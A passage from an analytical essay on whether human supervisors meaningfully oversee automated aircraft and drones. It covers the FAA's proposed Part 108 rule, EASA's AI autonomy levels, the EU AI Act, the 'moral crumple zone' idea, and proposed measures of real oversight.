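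Many of the 3,000 or more public comments were critical. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) summarises one common objection, that the proposal effectively rules out manual control and so removes human intervention as a safety backstop. This objection has little force for an emergency that lasts two seconds, because a remote human could not intervene in time anyway. It is stronger for slow failures, such as a bad position estimate that makes a drone drift towards a crowd. An order to fly home may then fail because the drone navigates by the same estimate. Manual control would help, but only if the coordinator had video or another independent view of the drone's position.

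Some operators, including the drone company DroneUp, oppose removing the pilot role. A proposal on DroneXL would leave most of Part 108 unchanged and add a category for low-risk flights, which a certificated remote pilot would fly by hand or along a simple programmed route.

Duquette, a former aircraft dispatcher, argues in *Clear Words, Safer Skies* that supervisors and coordinators should hold a certificate like a dispatcher's, with formal training and examinations. She objects that they would only have to be "familiar" with the airspace, with no standard for proving it. A dispatcher-style certificate seems a better fit than a pilot certificate. An airline dispatcher doesn't fly the aircraft, but US law makes the dispatcher jointly responsible with the captain for planning the flight, and responsible for cancelling it if it can't continue safely. A flight coordinator would still make those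 slow decisions.

Under the proposed experience requirement, a coordinator would need only five hours on the type of drone to qualify and five hours in each 12 months to stay current. If a serious problem occurred once in 1,000 flight hours, a coordinator who watched one aircraft for five hours would have a 0.5% chance of encountering such a problem. Watching 20 aircraft at once would raise the chance to about 10%. The FAA acknowledges in its framework for aircraft automation that pilots' proficiency depends on how often they perform a task. Coordinators would therefore need simulator training, which the five-hour requirement doesn't guarantee.

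The final rule may differ from the proposal. The FAA sent it to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 without publishing the text (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said that month that the coming rule was very close to what the public had already seen, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The FAA has a legal deadline of 7 December 2026 to issue the rule, according to Ryan. Until a final rule takes effect, the small-drone rules and individual waivers still apply.

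### How far the European rules reach

The EU's basic aviation regulation defines a remote pilot as someone who either flies the aircraft manually or monitors its automatic flight and remains able to intervene and change its course "at any time". On a literal reading, nobody meets that definition while an onboard system locks out remote commands during a terrain escape.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a more detailed scale for systems that use artificial intelligence:

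| EASA level | What the AI does | What the human can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | Presents information or supports a decision | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Carries out tasks to help the human reach a goal | Directs the system and can override it |
| 2B | Works jointly with the human towards a shared goal | Shares decisions and can take over |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | Supervises and can override it |
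| 3B | Decides and acts by itself | Cannot override it |

EASA's 2023 roadmap gives the loss of human oversight as an example of when level 3B might be needed. If traffic avoidance used machine learning, automatically flying a resolution advisory would be at level 3A if the remote pilot could cancel it, and at level 3B if the link were lost. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, but they cover only machine learning at levels 1 and 2, not the level 3 systems that would act in the fastest emergencies.

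Article 14 of the EU's AI Act seems to fill the gap by requiring companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. An aeroplane can't halt in the air, so an aviation version of the rule would need some safe manoeuvre instead.

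But Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aircraft. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by certain existing safety laws from most of the Act, including the uncrewed aircraft listed in Annex I. Article 108 instead requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it makes certain aviation rules about AI safety components. Article 14 can therefore influence an aircraft's design only through later aviation rules, and the Commission doesn't have to impose its requirements in full.

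Many of the systems with authority over time-critical emergencies may not count as AI under the Act, because its definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Auto-GCAS and Autoland probably fit that description.

### The moral crumple zone

The law may keep a human supervisor responsible for a flight even though the automation handles the most dangerous events before the supervisor can respond. Regulators and companies can still point to the supervisor as a safeguard, and if something goes wrong, the supervisor is the person named on the flight record.

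The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", in a 2019 paper of that name, for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure despite having had only limited control. The operator's role resembles that of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused more on operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

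The argument doesn't require anybody to plan this. A company may keep a supervisor in good faith, a regulator may insist on one, and an investigator may correctly find that the supervisor missed an alarm. Each decision can be reasonable by itself, but the combination can be unfair to the supervisor, because the alarm may have been one of hundreds and the supervisor may have had three seconds to respond.

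Who is held responsible also affects safety. If a company can blame an accident on a careless supervisor, it has less reason to fix the display or the software, and the next supervisor will face the same problem.

### Moving control to the people who write the rules

Defenders of automatic authority can accept Elish's warning and still reject the conclusion that oversight has been lost. A human who could never have acted in time gave no protection, so taking away that human's authority does not reduce safety. The people who design the system, set its limits and approve it then make the real decisions, and they have months to think. Hobbs and Li likewise define an autonomous system as one to which a human has given "delegated and bounded authority".

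Aviation already accepts this for some machinery. Computers control the fuel flow in modern jet engines, and The Air Current notes that they do it more consistently than a person could. Few people would want the captain to approve each change. Dietrich argues that automating a whole function is generally safer because it leaves less room for miscommunication between the human and the machine.

However, the claim that nothing is lost holds only for the fastest events. In the earlier example of human response times, a remote pilot succeeds 8% of the time with five seconds to respond and 94% of the time with 15. Removing the human gives up almost nothing at five seconds, but at 15 it removes a substantial safeguard, particularly when the automation has misread the situation. A company that removes human authority in both cases can't use the five-second case to justify the 15-second one.

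The defence also assumes that the people who write the rules will use their time well, and that somebody will hold them to account if they don't.

### What the accidents and rescues support

The Arizona rescue by Auto-GCAS supports the defenders. The student was unconscious and the instructor could only shout over the radio, so neither lost useful control when the computer took over. The Air Force had also decided in advance, over years of testing, which dives the system should interrupt.

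Autoland's first real landing supports Elish's argument. The two pilots aboard N479BR were legally in command and could have cancelled the system. The Air Current concluded that if the landing had failed, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed for using Autoland, whether or not they had the information they needed to supervise it. Their employer raised no questions about the design in its statement.

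The Boeing 737 MAX accidents support parts of both arguments. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing emphasised that crews already had procedures for responding, which directed attention towards the pilots. Later investigations found serious faults in the design and in the assumptions behind it. In 2021, US prosecutors charged Boeing itself with conspiracy to defraud the government. But the only individual they charged was a former chief technical pilot at the company, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

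The case also suggests that having time to decide does not make human control safe. Boeing had years to consider what a faulty sensor would do. The FAA had months after the first accident, but it let the aircraft keep flying despite its own forecast of more crashes.

After the Überlingen collision, blame fell first on the controller who had been working alone, and a man whose wife and two children died in the crash killed him in 2004. The air traffic company had tolerated leaving one controller in charge at night while the other rested. In 2007, five years after the collision, a Swiss court convicted four of its staff, including managers, of negligent homicide, putting more of the responsibility on people who could have changed that practice.

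Operators do sometimes deserve blame. US investigators attributed the Nogales drone crash mainly to the pilot's failure to follow a checklist when he changed consoles, although he had enough time to do so. They also criticised the agency's supervision of its drone programme. An investigation can avoid creating a moral crumple zone by examining both what the operator did and what they could have known and done in the time available.

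### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for judging human control that don't require a person to operate the system directly. The paper is mainly about autonomous weapons.

The first, **tracking**, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. An aircraft that chooses a field because it is empty should choose differently when people walk onto it.

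The second, **tracing**, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what its effects may be. That person must also recognise that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

A pilot who clicks "Send" on a pre-filled RA may meet neither condition. If the pilot would click whatever the screen showed, the manoeuvre doesn't respond to the pilot's reasons, and a pilot who doesn't know how the system chose it can't answer for the choice. But an aircraft can act without human involvement at the time and still meet both conditions, if its designers anticipated the right reasons and someone who understands the design will answer for it.

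The conditions are easier to state than to measure. People disagree about which reasons are relevant and, for example, how much weight a landing program should give to people on the ground. Tracing can also become a formality. A company could name an executive who has read a summary of the software and signed a form but doesn't understand how the software behaves when a sensor fails.

### Applying the conditions to a landing

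N479BR's landing is a useful test case because so much about it is public. Autoland responded to many of the things it should have, such as bad weather and high terrain, but it could not have responded to a blocked runway or other traffic, and it didn't let the crew change radio frequency. Those gaps matter more with two conscious pilots on board than with one unconscious pilot.

Tracing responsibility gives a different result for each group. Garmin's engineers set the ranking and understood its limits. The FAA certified the system for incapacitated pilots, but outsiders can't fully check that decision while the relaxed requirements remain undisclosed. The pilots could answer for leaving the system on, but hardly for its inability to go around, which their flight manual didn't mention.

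The Zipline drone that came down on a highway in Cypress, Texas, had nobody on board to cancel anything:

| | N479BR | The Zipline drone in Cypress |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the weights or limits? | Garmin's engineers ranked the airports | Presumably Zipline's engineers set the limits for ending a flight |
| Who approved them? | The FAA certified Autoland | The FAA authorises Zipline's flights; whether it examined these limits is unclear |
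| Who could have stopped the flight? | The two pilots, at any time | Zipline's staff before launch; nobody could undo a parachute release |
| Who has answered publicly? | Garmin and the operator, in part | Zipline, without giving the cause |

Tracing responsibility for the Cypress landing has to lead to people who were not usefully watching that flight. Zipline's managers had another chance to prevent it after the Greenville landing, when they could have paused similar flights until they knew the cause. Whether they should have depends on information the company hasn't published. Zipline may have a good internal account of who decided what, but without it the public can't tell whether the drone responded to a real danger in the way its designers intended.

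### Signs of real oversight

An operator can claim that humans supervise its aircraft without showing that they make any difference. Four things would let an outsider check.

The operator should measure how long supervisors take from the alert until their command reaches the aircraft, and compare this with the time available in each kind of event. With the response times assumed earlier, 95% of commands would arrive within about 16 seconds, including a two-second link delay. If the operator required 95% of commands to arrive in time, it could not count a human as a safeguard for any event that allows less time than that. The measurements should come from ordinary shifts, because people in a trial are expecting an alert.

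If a supervisor approves every proposal, the automation may be making no mistakes, or the supervisor may not be checking. The approval rate can't distinguish the two. Instructors could hide 20 wrong proposals among several hundred correct ones in a simulator and count how many the supervisor catches. If the supervisor catches none, the display or the training is inadequate, or people can't do the task in the time allowed. This also tests whether it would be fair to blame the supervisor for missing a wrong proposal during a real flight.

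Somebody on duty should be able to ground the fleet without asking a manager who is responsible for deliveries. A written policy is weak evidence that they can. Better evidence would be a record of each time staff stopped flights, including what they knew, how long it took to get the aircraft down, and whether anyone reversed the decision. Regulators need the same power, and they need to receive fault data soon enough to use it.

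The record of interventions that changed outcomes has to include the harmful ones. Suppose the automation makes 10,000 proposals, of which 10 are wrong, and a supervisor catches eight of the errors but also rejects 1% of the correct proposals, or about 100. If each needless rejection does a tenth as much harm as a missed error, the supervisor causes more harm than they prevent. Harmful interventions can happen in practice. In NASA's helicopter simulation, every severe loss of separation followed a pilot's attempt to return to course too early. To judge an intervention, the operator can replay the flight in a simulator without it.

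None of the five operations compared in the previous section appears to publish all of this, or a full record of interventions that changed outcomes. Zipline publishes a safety record for its whole operation, but not one for its supervisors' decisions. Reliable Robotics has published measurements of its link delay, which cover part of the first sign. The US Air Force publishes accident rates for the MQ-9 and summaries of its investigations into serious accidents. These records can show when a crew failed to save an aircraft, but not how often crews succeeded.

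Part 108 would give the FAA more data. Operators would have to report unplanned landings, losses of control and lost communications within ten days, according to Pilot Institute. Manufacturers would have to keep flight data for at least two years. The FAA also wants operators to record the names of the people assigned to each flight, but its summary of the required records doesn't mention the commands those people gave. Without the commands, an investigator would know whom to question but might not know whether that person could have prevented the accident. For each event, operators could also report when the alert appeared, when any human command took effect, and what the aircraft would probably have done without it.
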